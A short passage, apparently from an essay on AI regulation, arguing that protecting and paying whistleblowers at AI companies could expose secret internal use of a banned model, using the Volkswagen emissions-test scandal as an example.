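Protecting and paying whistleblowers could raise the chance of detection. In 2015, after Volkswagen had spent months giving regulators false explanations for its cars' emissions, an employee defied instructions and told them about the software that cheated the tests. Salvador recommends stronger protection for AI companies' employees for this reason. Such protection would help expose secret internal use of a banned model, since the engineers using it would know, but it would help less with careless testing, since the testers might not realize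 they were being careless.
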